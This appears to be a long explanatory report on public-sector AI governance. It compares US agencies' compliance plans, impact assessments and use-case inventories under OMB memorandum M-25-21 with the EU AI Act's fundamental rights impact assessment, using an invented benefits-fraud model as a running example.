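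A compliance plan describes a procedure, while an impact assessment applies one to a particular system. The benefits agency's plan might require the fraud office to fill in a form and a board to review it. The plan wouldn't cover the six-week payment stop, and the agency could have written the same plan before it had a fraud model. That generality is also a plan's main strength, because it lets the agency settle who must approve projects before anyone knows which ones will be difficult.

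### The first plans, in 2024

Agencies had already written one set of plans under M-24-10. In the Stanford study *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) searched for public documents from 266 agencies up to 20 October 2024. They found 42 plans and 13 statements that an agency had no AI to cover. They reconstructed OMB's template from wording quoted in several plans, turned it into 18 criteria, and scored each plan against them.

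Of the 35 largest agencies, 30 (86%) had published a plan or a statement, although some were late. This was a better result than under a similar order from 2019, when only five of 40 agencies had published the required plans.

The plans often named a measure without explaining how it would work. Of the 42 plans, 37 included an internal AI board, but only 14 explained how the board would achieve its aims. Twenty-five agencies had guidance on generative AI, 14 specified safeguards for it, and nine described how those safeguards worked.

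Wang and colleagues measured formal compliance and could not tell whether any of the procedures worked. After anonymous interviews with Chief AI Officers, they worried about "compliance theater", in which following the rules matters more than leading the agency's use of AI. They blamed this partly on short deadlines and a narrow focus on risk management, which gives some support to the Trump administration's case for fewer rules.

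### Four plans from 2025

The second round of agency compliance plans started badly. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found about 20 plans. For nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies, it found neither a plan nor the separate AI strategy that was also due. NASA and the Justice Department mentioned the government shutdown when FedScoop asked, so comparing this round with 2024 is a little unfair.

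The plans that did appear gave very different answers to the same questions.

| Agency | Who decides that a use is high-impact | Form | Independent review | Who can grant a waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management (OPM) | AI Governance Board | AI Impact Assessment | The same board | The same board |
| Labor | Chief AI Officer's office and the office that wants the AI, jointly | Impact Assessment Form | Seven policy offices, plus an outside auditor if the Chief AI Officer's staff helped build the tool | Chief AI Officer's office, which expects none |
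| Homeland Security | Department officials, whom the Chief AI Officer can overrule | The department's own risk framework | Someone who did not develop the system | Chief AI Officer, with the senior AI official of the division concerned |
| Energy | The department, working with the owner of the use | Checklist | A working group confirms that the minimum practices are in place | Chief AI Officer |

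At OPM, one board can label a system, review its assessment and excuse it from a requirement. According to *AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, by acting Chief AI Officer Ashmore (2025), the agency's director chairs the board, which includes the general counsel and the senior privacy official and meets at least quarterly. M-25-21 gives the power to excuse systems from requirements to the Chief AI Officer personally, but at OPM that officer is only the board's vice-chair.

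But OPM also goes further than M-25-21 requires by using the impact assessment to decide whether a system is high-impact. The memorandum requires an assessment only after an agency has decided that a system is high-impact. Under OPM's plan, the benefits agency would have to describe in writing what its fraud model does before deciding that the model is not high-impact.

The Department of Labor divides the review among more offices. Kuppa (2025), in *Compliance Plan Office of Management and Budget Memorandum M-25-21*, lists those responsible for civil rights, disability, privacy, personnel, data, procurement and law. If the Chief AI Officer's staff and the office that wants the AI can't agree, the department does not authorise the use. The outside audit is a sensible addition because the Chief AI Officer's staff would otherwise be checking their own work.

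Labor's procedure would probably catch several of the fraud model's problems. The civil rights office would ask about Group X, and the privacy office would ask about the claim records. None of the seven is responsible for asking how people pay their rent for six weeks, though one might think to ask.

The Department of Energy relies more on self-reporting. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025), the owners of AI uses report them, and a High-Impact AI Working Group has written a checklist for deciding which uses qualify as high-impact. The department also asks for the checklist when it reviews AI purchases. A team that built its own model and considered it routine could go unnoticed until the annual inventory.

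Homeland Security's first and third answers in the table are M-25-21's general rules. The department added a risk framework, which it had promised the year before. Its waiver process also mostly follows M-25-21, but requires the Chief AI Officer to coordinate with the senior AI official of the division concerned.

The EEOC, a smaller agency which enforces laws against job discrimination, requires anyone proposing a high-impact use of AI to submit a detailed impact assessment and a summary of test results. This is one of the better ideas among the agencies, and it fills one of the gaps in M-25-21.

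In *Who Governs Government AI?*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, Langevin (2026) argues that agencies need different ways of judging risk because a medical tool and a benefits tool can do different kinds of harm. That doesn't explain why their waiver procedures should differ. The procedures more likely differ because some agencies have far more staff and experience than others. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole, was still working out its waiver procedure.

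Of the 20 plans FedScoop examined, 17 covered waivers, but no agency said it had granted one. Agencies may have intended to follow every practice, or they may have found it easier to avoid the practices by deciding that uses weren't high-impact.

### Who has time to review?

These procedures need staff, but in the Stanford study, 89% of the publicly named Chief AI Officers already had another senior job. Only 20 agencies asked for staff to support the role in their 2025 budgets, and each one except the Defense Department asked for between one and nine people. Agencies may have paid for the work from other budgets, but the Commerce Department described AI governance as "broadly unfunded".

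Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general praised the department for appointing a Chief AI Officer and setting up working groups, but listed 20 areas for improvement. According to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*, the department lacked the resources to adequately monitor whether its AI complied with privacy and civil rights requirements. The department also had no formal process for validating the data it reported about its AI, which is a problem for anyone relying on its inventory.

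The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found weaknesses in a different set of assessments, on the risks AI poses to critical infrastructure. None fully evaluated the level of risk, because none combined how bad a harm would be and how likely it was into one measure. The agencies said they had been given only 90 days. Neither audit covered the impact assessments M-25-21 requires, but a rushed team could easily make the same mistake in those.

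The federal government lost thousands of workers in 2025, according to Government Executive (2026). In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the people or the contract support. He would still give AI agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026).

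Rojas is one official, and a Customs and Border Protection adviser at the same event favoured human oversight. But the remark is awkward for M-25-21, which makes human oversight a minimum practice, and even more so for agencies that avoid the high-impact label by promising that a person will carefully check the AI's output.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

The public can follow agencies' progress mainly through their use case inventories. In *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), OMB told agencies to publish their inventories by 28 January 2026 and then update them as needed to show that they had met the April deadline.

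For each fully deployed high-impact use, the agency answers nine questions about risk. Seven are multiple choice, including questions about whether it has completed an impact assessment and whether anyone has independently reviewed the use. Another lists ways to collect feedback. Only one requires a written answer, in which the agency describes the potential impacts and how it identified them.

The January inventories showed that much work remained. Agents at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of Homeland Security, had been using an app called Mobile Fortify since May 2025 to compare people's faces and fingerprints with government records. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that ICE was still working on the impact assessment, had not yet identified the app's potential impacts, and had no process for people to contest a result. ICE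 had until April to meet these requirements, but the app had already been in use for eight months, so the assessment could no longer inform the decision to start using it.

Several Justice Department agencies were also still working on their assessments, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

When the deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. As FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports, the results varied widely:

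- Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others out of deployment.
- Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified some uses as not high-impact.
- Several departments, including Homeland Security and Justice, had not posted an update.

Veterans Affairs' result is the most encouraging because the department moved four uses out of deployment, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. The 90 completed entries are harder to interpret, because a completed field only shows that someone chose an answer.

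The missing updates might mean that a department finished its assessments but was slow to publish, or that it kept using AI it should have switched off. OMB could find out by asking for the assessments, but the public could not.

### Homeland Security's late update

Homeland Security posted its update in July 2026, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version. The department had filled in most of the risk fields for its high-impact uses, but it had also changed the status of several systems:

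| System | Change | Explanation in the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on travellers' own mobile devices | High-impact to not high-impact; earlier answers about risk erased | None |
| Search of visa applicants' records, with facial recognition | High-impact to not high-impact | It works as an advanced search and is not a principal basis for decisions |
| "Answer Engine", an airport screening tool | Raised to high-impact | None, but the risk fields are filled in |
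| Licence plate capture and analysis | Deployed to pilot; answers about risk erased | None |
| "Hurricane Score", which rated how likely noncitizens were to abscond | Retired | Not reported |

The licence plate system shows why the exemption for pilots needs limits. ICE had reported the tool as operational since September 2025. Calling it a pilot ten months later exempts it from the minimum practices if its use is in fact limited. ICE may have cut the system back to a genuine trial, but the inventory doesn't show that it did.

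Some of the erased answers contained little information. Those for the licence plate tool had all read "in-progress". OMB's form requires the nine answers only for uses that are both high-impact and fully deployed, which explains part of the pattern. But the form does not require agencies to delete answers they have already published, and deleting them makes it harder to check whether the change was justified.

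The retirement of Hurricane Score could be the most important change in the table. ICE had used it since February 2019 on people living in the community while their cases proceeded. If an impact assessment led ICE to drop it, that would be strong evidence that the requirement works. ICE could also have dropped it because it was inaccurate or out of date. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that it had not helped ICE as intended.

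### The August 2026 memo on hiring

M-25-21 presumes that AI used in federal hiring is high-impact. In its memo of 27 August 2026, OPM advised agencies that four common uses generally aren't:

- drafting job announcements, qualification requirements and interview questions
- supporting the evaluation of applicants, for example by screening and summarising CVs
- checking for missing documents before a final job offer
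- analysing hiring that has already finished.

The memo doesn't change the definition of high-impact AI, and M-25-21 prevails where the two conflict. OPM consulted OMB, but agencies still have to make and document their own decisions. In practice, though, the memo largely reverses the starting assumption. An agency that would previously have assumed its CV screener needed an impact assessment now has model wording for explaining why it doesn't.

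The first and last uses on the list are fairly easy to accept. A badly drafted job announcement can put people off, but an official has to review it before anyone else sees it. The second use is much harder to accept, and OPM's appendix goes further, describing how even a system that scores and ranks candidates could avoid the label.

OPM's conditions require an official to examine the applicant's whole file as well as the AI's summary, and to justify the decision from the file. The official should be able to reach the same result from the original documents. If officials merely approve what the AI produces, the agency must treat the use as high-impact, regardless of its written procedure.

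These conditions make it hard for an agency to save a lot of time and still keep the exemption. Suppose 300 people apply for a job and an official needs ten minutes to read each file properly, which adds up to 50 hours. The AI might speed up the reading by pointing to the relevant lines, but it can't replace it. If the official reads only the 20 files the AI recommends, the other 280 applicants have lost their chance because of the AI's output, and the exemption no longer applies.

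OPM wants to cut the average time to hire from 87 days to 80, so managers will be under pressure to read less. Under the model wording, an agency would revisit its decision if tests or audits show that the human review isn't working. But once an agency decides a use isn't high-impact, M-25-21's monitoring requirement no longer applies, so the agency may not have that evidence.

Agencies must still check that the AI applies veterans' preference correctly, that disabled applicants can use the system, that applicants' data is protected, that each hiring action leaves an audit trail, and that people can ask for an adverse eligibility decision to be reconsidered. None of these checks requires agencies to compare how often the system selects people from different demographic groups. OPM lists analyzing past hiring for such differences as an acceptable use of AI, but does not make this analysis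 a condition of using AI to screen people.

The memo also doesn't fit well with OPM's own compliance plan. Under that plan, a hiring tool at OPM would go through an impact assessment before the board decided whether it was high-impact. In the memo, OPM advises other agencies that an official can make this decision by describing the workflow and explaining why the AI's output isn't a principal basis for the result.

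### Correction or avoidance?

Agencies may be reclassifying these tools because the original labels were too broad. M-25-21's list of uses presumed to be high-impact covers whole fields, such as law enforcement and hiring. Within those fields, an advanced search function probably doesn't need the same safeguards as software that recommends detaining someone.

In its blog post on the memo, OPM also pointed out that an HR employee who tries AI risks being accused of misusing it, while the benefits of faster hiring go to other people. These incentives will tend to push the employee toward the more cautious label, even when it is wrong.

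The other explanation is that agencies are avoiding the work of an assessment. Near the deadline, a manager with an unfinished assessment could finish it, switch the system off, ask for a waiver, or decide that the use had never been high-impact. The last option takes by far the least work. In January, Homeland Security had 51 active high-impact uses. It had presumed another 46 to be high-impact and then decided they were not, mostly because the AI only supported a human decision.

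One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department argued that the tool only produces addresses in a standard format, and so isn't a principal basis for any decision. That may be a correct reading of the definition. But if the tool gets an address wrong, officers could turn up at the wrong home, and an impact assessment is supposed to consider the people who live there.

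The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is an even more extreme case. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* found two high-impact uses among nearly 450. The share was 59% at Veterans Affairs, which also runs medical services. The two departments do different work, but probably not different enough to explain a gap this large.

In 2024, HHS listed a tool that helped staff work through a backlog of reports about the safety of children released from its care. The tool was to recommend which reports to review first, and HHS classed it as safety-impacting. The 2025 inventory lists a very similar tool under a new name. Its description mentions extracting data and checking that forms are complete, but not prioritizing reports, and HHS decided it wasn't high-impact.

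The inventory does not show whether HHS stopped the tool from prioritising or only removed the word. HHS was right to reconsider the label if the tool no longer influences which child gets help first, but if only the wording changed, this was avoidance.

Another HHS entry is harder to defend. The department plans to use AI to review scholarship essays and "do the first cut at scoring", but doesn't list the system as presumed high-impact. A low first score could easily decide who gets a scholarship, especially if staff are too busy to read every essay again. The system isn't in use yet, so HHS can still reconsider.

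Both readings are probably right about some systems. The visa records search looks like a plausible correction, while Customs and Border Protection has given the public no reason to accept its change to the traveller identity tool. Overall, the evidence leans towards avoidance. Homeland Security raised the label for only one system, and agencies keep using the "principal basis" argument without showing how people use the output. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that HHS's justifications were only two sentences long. Anex-Ries also noted in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) that OPM's memo uses similar reasoning.

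Agencies could settle many of these disputes with fairly simple evidence. Besides counting how often staff overrule the AI, they could report how long staff spend on each case and whether staff make the same decisions without seeing its output. If the benefits agency wanted to argue that its investigators, not its model, decided whose payments to stop, it could have them review a sample of claims with the model's flags hidden. If they chose very different claims than they did with the flags visible, the flags would be determining many of their decisions.

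### What an inventory can prove

The inventories are useful for checking dates and finding contradictions. Homeland Security's July update disclosed that ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, although the January version had listed it as not yet deployed. Comparing versions also showed which answers had disappeared. People outside the department could not have learned this from a compliance plan.

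They are much less useful for judging the quality of an assessment. The benefits agency could truthfully report that it had tested its model, completed an assessment, had it independently reviewed and set up an appeal process. Under potential impacts, it could write that "some payments may be delayed". A reader would not learn that four in five flags were wrong, that the delay lasted six weeks, or what the reviewer thought of the assessment.

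The inventory has no fields for several parts of the assessment, including the reviewer's comments, the costs, and the name of the official who accepted the risk. It records which demographic variables a model uses, but not whether the model's results differ between groups. Some public pages show even less. The Department of Labor's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists each system's name, description, status and whether it is high-impact, so visitors can't see much of what the department's seven policy offices discussed.

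It would help if OMB's form asked agencies for a link to a system's AI impact assessment, as it already does for the privacy impact assessment when there is a public one. Agencies may already withhold details that the law protects, but not to avoid embarrassment, and OMB could apply the same rule to the AI impact assessments. The benefits agency could then remove anything that would help fraudsters, but it would have to keep the information about the 4,000 honest claimants.

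## 2024 to 2026: the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, requires certain deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they start using a high-risk AI system. Those rights are the ones in the EU's Charter, such as data protection, non-discrimination, social security and an effective remedy. Public bodies that use high-risk AI will have to send their assessments to a regulator, whereas a US agency can keep its AI impact assessment on file and tell the public little more than that it exists.

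Nobody has had to complete a FRIA under the Act yet. The requirement was due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amendment that postponed it to 2 December 2027.

### Which deployers need one

The duty covers systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, and applies to:

- public bodies
- private organisations that provide public services, such as a company that runs a hospital
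- any organisation that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life or health insurance.

Systems for critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, are exempt. The duty also doesn't apply to most private companies. A retailer that uses AI to reject job applicants doesn't have to carry out a FRIA, even though the system is high-risk under Annex III, which covers recruitment. CECU, a Spanish consumer federation, criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025).

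The invented benefits agency is a public body, so it needs a FRIA if its fraud model is high-risk. Annex III includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A model whose flags stop payment for six weeks probably counts, although suspending a benefit isn't on the list. The software company could argue that its product does none of these things if it sells the model only as a way to choose which claims to investigate.

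That argument could leave the agency worse off. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose and so makes it high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The original supplier must then help, for example by handing over technical documentation and explaining known limitations. But under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, the supplier does not have to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A cautious supplier will presumably specify this in every contract, so the agency would have to meet a provider's duties without much of what the supplier knows about the system.

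### What the assessment must contain

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* lists six elements, in this order:

1. the deployer's processes in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose
2. how long and how often it intends to use the system
3. the categories of people and groups that this use is likely to affect
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information
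5. how the deployer will carry out human oversight, following the instructions for use
6. what it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and a way to complain.

The first element helps the 4,000 honest claimants because the agency would have to describe its process, which includes the payment stop. The third isn't limited to people whose data the agency holds, so it can include a claimant's children and landlord. The fourth has no short list of rights like the one in the US memorandum, so unpaid rent is harder to leave out.

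The sixth element covers what happens after something goes wrong, but apart from human oversight, Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to plan how to prevent harm. ENNHRI (2025), the network of European national human rights institutions, wanted official guidance to stress that prevention is the assessment's main purpose.

The list also omits the system's benefits, the alternatives to it, and any decision about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under Article 27, the agency could write that 4,000 honest claimants will go six weeks without money, describe its complaints form, and launch the model. Other law might stop it, since public bodies must respect the Charter whenever they apply EU law, and a claimant's lawyer could use the assessment as evidence.

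The deployer doesn't have to consult anyone either. An explanatory recital suggests involving representatives of the affected groups where appropriate, but the article doesn't mention it. A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is stricter on this point, because the GDPR requires organisations to seek the views of data subjects where appropriate.

### Updates and notification

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. This saves work when the uses are alike, but two uses of the same software can differ. For example, an FRIA from another agency that kept paying claimants during investigations would be a poor substitute for one about a six-week payment stop.

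If a deployer considers any of the six elements out of date, it must update that element. Extending the payment stop to ten weeks would change the process described in the first element and probably the risks described in the fourth. There is no fixed schedule for reviews, so an agency that doesn't look for changes may not notice that its FRIA needs updating.

After completing the assessment, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, and sends it the filled-in official template. The deployer may be exempt from notifying when an authority has allowed the exceptional use of a system for reasons such as public security. The regulator doesn't have to approve the FRIA, and Article 27 sets no waiting period, so the benefits agency could begin stopping payments the day after it sends the form.

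Other people may see the results. A body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality regulator, can ask the market surveillance authority for documents it needs, and the authority must get them from the deployer if necessary. Public authorities must also enter a summary of the FRIA's findings in an EU database that will be mostly public. Claimants may not be able to read the whole assessment, but they should learn more than they would from a US inventory entry.

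The penalty for skipping a FRIA is less clear. The Act's list of infringements punishable by fines of up to €15 million includes breaches of the deployer duties in Article 26, but not of the FRIA duty in Article 27. Each member state must set penalties for infringements outside the list, and can decide whether and how far to fine public bodies. An agency that skipped a FRIA might therefore face a large fine in one country and a warning in another.

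### The provider's own checks

The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, which includes identifying and reducing foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment to establish that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. Most providers of Annex III systems can do this assessment themselves, and only biometric systems may need an outside body.

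Fundamental rights are therefore a concern for the provider as well as the deployer. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes a draft European standard for the provider's risk management that covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and explicitly considers vulnerable people.

In the benefits case, the software company could test whether the model is less accurate for Group X, correct the training data, and warn customers that a flag is not proof of fraud. But the six-week payment stop is the agency's policy, so the model could pass its conformity assessment even though the agency's use of it should fail a fundamental rights impact assessment.

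The FRIA also depends on what the provider discloses. If the instructions for use omit the fact that four in five flags are wrong, the agency will underestimate the harm, even if it describes its own process carefully.

### The amendment of July 2026

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). It delays the rules for Annex III systems by 16 months because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready.

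This is a good reason to delay the provider's duties, since a company can't easily show that it meets an unfinished standard. It is a weaker reason to delay the FRIA, because the benefits agency doesn't need a technical standard to find out how its claimants pay their rent. But the agency would have had no official template to fill in, and in some countries perhaps no regulator to send the assessment to.

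If a provider lawfully put a type of system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, but a bank with an old credit model has no such deadline.

If the agency launched its model on 1 December 2027, it could use the model for 32 months without a FRIA. The model would wrongly flag 4,000 honest claims a year, or more than 10,000 in that time. Extending the payment stop might not end the exemption, because it would change the agency's rule and not the system's design. The agency would still need a DPIA throughout, which is some protection.

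The delay also affects the right under Article 86 to ask for an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI. According to a presentation from the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Article 86 therefore has no practical effect before then.

The amendment also rewrote Article 27(4), which applies when a DPIA already meets some of the FRIA's requirements. Under the old wording, the FRIA "shall complement that data protection impact assessment". Under the wording now in the Official Journal, the deployer may "include cross-references to the relevant sections" of the DPIA, or include relevant parts of it in the FRIA.

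The old sentence could mean that the FRIA was a supplement covering only what the DPIA had missed. The new one fits better with a complete FRIA that reuses some answers from the DPIA. A deployer can't submit a DPIA as its FRIA, because the reuse applies only to requirements that the DPIA already meets. The recitals don't explain the change, so this reading is based only on the wording.

### The Commission's draft template

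The European Commission's AI Office published a draft FRIA template on 16 November 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the office prepared it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The template follows the six elements of Article 27 and adds questions to guide deployers through them. A draft explanatory notice covers which deployers need a FRIA, when they need it, and how their duty relates to the provider's.

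The public can comment on the draft template until 15 January 2027. ENNHRI had called for public consultation, so at least that request has been met. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final, and an online version should make it easier to fill in.

Because agencies have to submit the form, its questions matter more than those in a voluntary guide. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* sets out a five-phase process aimed mainly at public authorities, but a busy agency will probably start with the form. Following Article 27 closely keeps the form tied to the law, but the law's list has no heading for alternatives or for the final decision.

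The office also invited deployers to test the draft on one of their own systems, with applications due by 4 December. It plans to choose a balanced range of organisations and uses if too many apply. The test should show which questions are confusing, but not whether different teams answer them consistently, because each team will assess a different system.

### Rating the harm to one right

Article 27 requires deployers to identify risks but gives no method for judging their size. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, has developed one of the most detailed methods. His paper *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) discusses the elements of a model template. He also led the working group behind the model that the Catalan data protection authority presented in January 2025.

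In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, Mantelero (2026) then adapted the method for researchers seeking EU funding. The Commission's research department issued this guidance in May 2026, but it isn't official EU guidance on Article 27. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the guidance's research dates from early 2024 and that the guidance doesn't mention the July amendment's new dates.

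The assessor first identifies which rights the system could affect, then rates the overall risk to each one separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating combines the likelihood of harm, based on how probable it is and how many people are exposed, with its severity, based on how grave it would be and how much effort it would take to overcome.

For the benefits agency, an obvious right to start with is social security, which Article 34 of the Charter covers. The assessor might reason as follows:

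| Question | Evidence | Possible rating |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | The model wrongly flags thousands of claims every year, and each flag stops payment | Very high |
| Exposure | 4,000 of 100,000 claims | Medium |
| Gravity | Six weeks without income, which could mean missed rent and debt | High |
| Effort to overcome | The agency pays the arrears, but can't give back a lost home | High |

An assessor could defend a rating of high for likelihood, for severity and overall, but another could reach a different result from the same facts. The 4,000 honest claims are 4% of all claims but 80% of the flagged ones, so exposure depends on which group the assessor considers. The effort needed also looks low if the assessor counts only the delayed money, which the agency repays in full. The method doesn't remove these judgements, but it records them separately so that a reviewer can find them.

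The assessor then plans mitigations and rates the right again. If the agency kept paying until an investigator had read the file and found real evidence, most honest claimants would lose nothing, and the gravity rating could fall to low. A better audit trail wouldn't change any of the four answers, though in Canada it could help lower the agency's total score.

It might help with another right, though, the right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the Charter. Claimants can't challenge a flag they don't know about, and good records would make a challenge easier. Even then, an appeal that takes eight weeks can't prevent or shorten a six-week payment stop. The agency would have to speed up its appeals or restart payments while it considers them, and its answers about social security wouldn't lead it to do either.

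### Why there is no total score

The May guidance doesn't turn these levels into numbers or average them across rights. An average could hide serious problems. Suppose an assessor scored the four levels from 1 to 4, and the fraud model got 3 for social security, 3 for an effective remedy, 1 for data protection and 1 for freedom of expression. The average would be 2, or medium, although neither of the two serious problems is medium. If the assessor added two more rights that the model barely touches and scored each 1, the average would fall to about 1.7, even though claimants would be no better off.

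Numerical scores can also be misleading within a single right. If the assessor multiplied probability by gravity, a nearly certain nuisance (4 × 1) and an unlikely catastrophe (1 × 4) would both score 4, even though they need different responses. The levels are only ranked, and nobody has established that "very high" is exactly twice as bad as "medium".

Under Article 52 of the Charter, a limit on a right must be necessary and proportionate and must respect the essence of that right. A public body therefore can't justify a bad result for one right by pointing out how well it protects another.

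Unlike some other assessments, a questionnaire from MediaLaws (2025) gives its answers numerical risk levels. For example, the level is 10 if a system has a generative component that uses personal data, and this could lead it to generate unexpected or undesired content. Otherwise, the level is 1. The levels go into a "Risk Indicator", but at least one answer suspends the whole questionnaire regardless of the other levels.

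A single number makes systems easy to sort. An organisation with 50 systems has to decide which to examine first, and 200 separate ratings may not help much. Instead of combining the ratings into one number, it could start with any system rated "very high" for any right. This would set priorities without letting a good rating cancel a bad one.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a similar method called HUDERIA, which its AI committee adopted in November 2024. An organisation using it analyses the context, engages with the people affected, assesses the impacts and plans mitigations. It considers how serious and how probable an impact is, how many people it would reach and whether they could recover, which is close to Mantelero's four questions. HUDERIA is voluntary but broader than Article 27, because it also covers democracy and the rule of law and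 makes engagement a separate part of the process. If the benefits agency used HUDERIA, it would have to plan how to hear from claimants, while Article 27 would let it write the FRIA without meeting any.

### A FRIA and a DPIA side by side

The benefits agency would need both a DPIA and a FRIA, so it would describe the same model twice. DPD en xarxa, a network of data protection officers in Catalonia, has produced a form for organisations in this position. Its *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* opens with a shared description of the project, including the data, the AI system and the organisations involved. It then has questions on whether each assessment is necessary, and a separate part for each assessment.

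Both assessments can use the shared description. The extent of the overlap in the other rows below is based on comparing the DPIA part with Article 27.

| | DPIA | FRIA | Can the agency reuse its answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Claim records, the model, and the staff who see its flags | The same | Yes |
| Data rules | Legal basis, retention, accuracy and security | Not required | Not needed |
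| People affected | Claimants whose data the agency holds | Also their children and landlords | Partly |
| Harm | Risks to claimants from the use of their data | Risks to every affected group, rated right by right | Partly |
| Period and frequency of use | Not a separate heading | About 5,000 flags a year, for as long as the agency plans to use the model | Only if the description covers it |
| Complaints | How claimants can see or correct their data, or object to its use | How they can challenge the payment stop | Partly |

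Copying from the DPIA into the FRIA is risky where the two only partly overlap. The agency's DPIA might explain how a claimant can correct an address. If the agency pasted that into the FRIA's section on complaints, the section would be filled in, but a claimant whose address was correct and who had received no money would still not know what to do.

One of the form's opening questions, missing from Article 27, is whether less intrusive methods could achieve the same results. This should lead the agency to consider paying claimants while it investigates them. But the form's example is synthetic data, so a team could easily think only about using less personal information and answer no.

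In October 2026, the Catalan authority also released free software for carrying out a FRIA. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reports that it runs on ordinary desktop computers and rates four risk indicators for each affected right. It should be useful to small public bodies that can't afford a consultant, although they can't use it to find out how people would be affected in practice, such as what happens to a household after six weeks without income.

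### One assessment or two?

Organisations that already carry out DPIAs have reason to want one merged assessment. The same people would probably write both documents about the same system in the same month, and a good DPIA of the fraud model would already cover missed rent and discrimination. The time spent copying the description into a second form could be spent talking to claimants. The July amendment partly addresses this by letting deployers reuse parts of the DPIA.

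Mantelero accepts that a DPIA is supposed to cover more than data protection, but argues that in practice it mostly doesn't. When assessors consider other rights in a DPIA, they justify their conclusions in data protection terms. According to the May guidance, this "largely obscures the rationale of the assessment" for those other rights. For the benefits agency, the DPIA might conclude that the model uses no more data than it needs, but that wouldn't justify leaving an honest claimant unpaid.

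Many of the privacy professionals interviewed in 2025 complained that assessments concentrated on risks to the organisation, which supports Mantelero's argument. A merged form would probably go to the same privacy office, which would complete it the way it handles privacy assessments.

But if that privacy office also writes the FRIA, it may reach the same conclusions under different headings. ENNHRI wanted the people who carry out FRIAs to have expertise in fundamental rights, or get help from someone who has it, and to address collective harms. Those demands seem more important than the number of documents. For example, someone who has worked with people on benefits is likely to ask about rent in either assessment.

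Sharing facts between the DPIA and the FRIA but keeping the analyses separate looks like the best compromise, and the Catalan template roughly does this. Its DPIA part is 40 pages long and its FRIA part is five. The page counts exaggerate the difference, because the assessor has to repeat the FRIA tables for each affected right, but a team that has finished 40 pages on data protection may have little energy left to assess rights such as social security.

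The agency could avoid this by filling in the last five pages first. If it decided, based on the ratings, to keep paying claimants during investigations, it would have to describe a different process in the DPIA.

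## 2021 to 2026: studies of the people who write assessments

An official template can set the questions in a fundamental rights assessment, but people still have to answer them. Researchers have started to study these people, mostly in workshops and online experiments with invented products.

An assessment can "work" in several senses. The method might help the benefits agency's assessor notice that honest claimants will go six weeks without money. The finished document might then persuade the head of the fraud programme to change the payment rule, and claimants might keep up with their rent as a result. There is now a fair amount of evidence on whether assessments help people notice risks, a little on whether they change decisions, and apparently none on whether fewer people get hurt.

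### Brainstorming with and without AI

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* describes the main experiment on noticing risks, which researchers from the University of Melbourne and Nokia Bell Labs ran in the summer of 2025. They designed an AI assistant in five workshops with 28 people, then tested it in ten more workshops with 54 people. The participants were private-sector workers, researchers and students.

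Each team pretended to be the developers of either a companionship chatbot or a medical system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. They listed the product's benefits, its risks and ways to reduce the risks.

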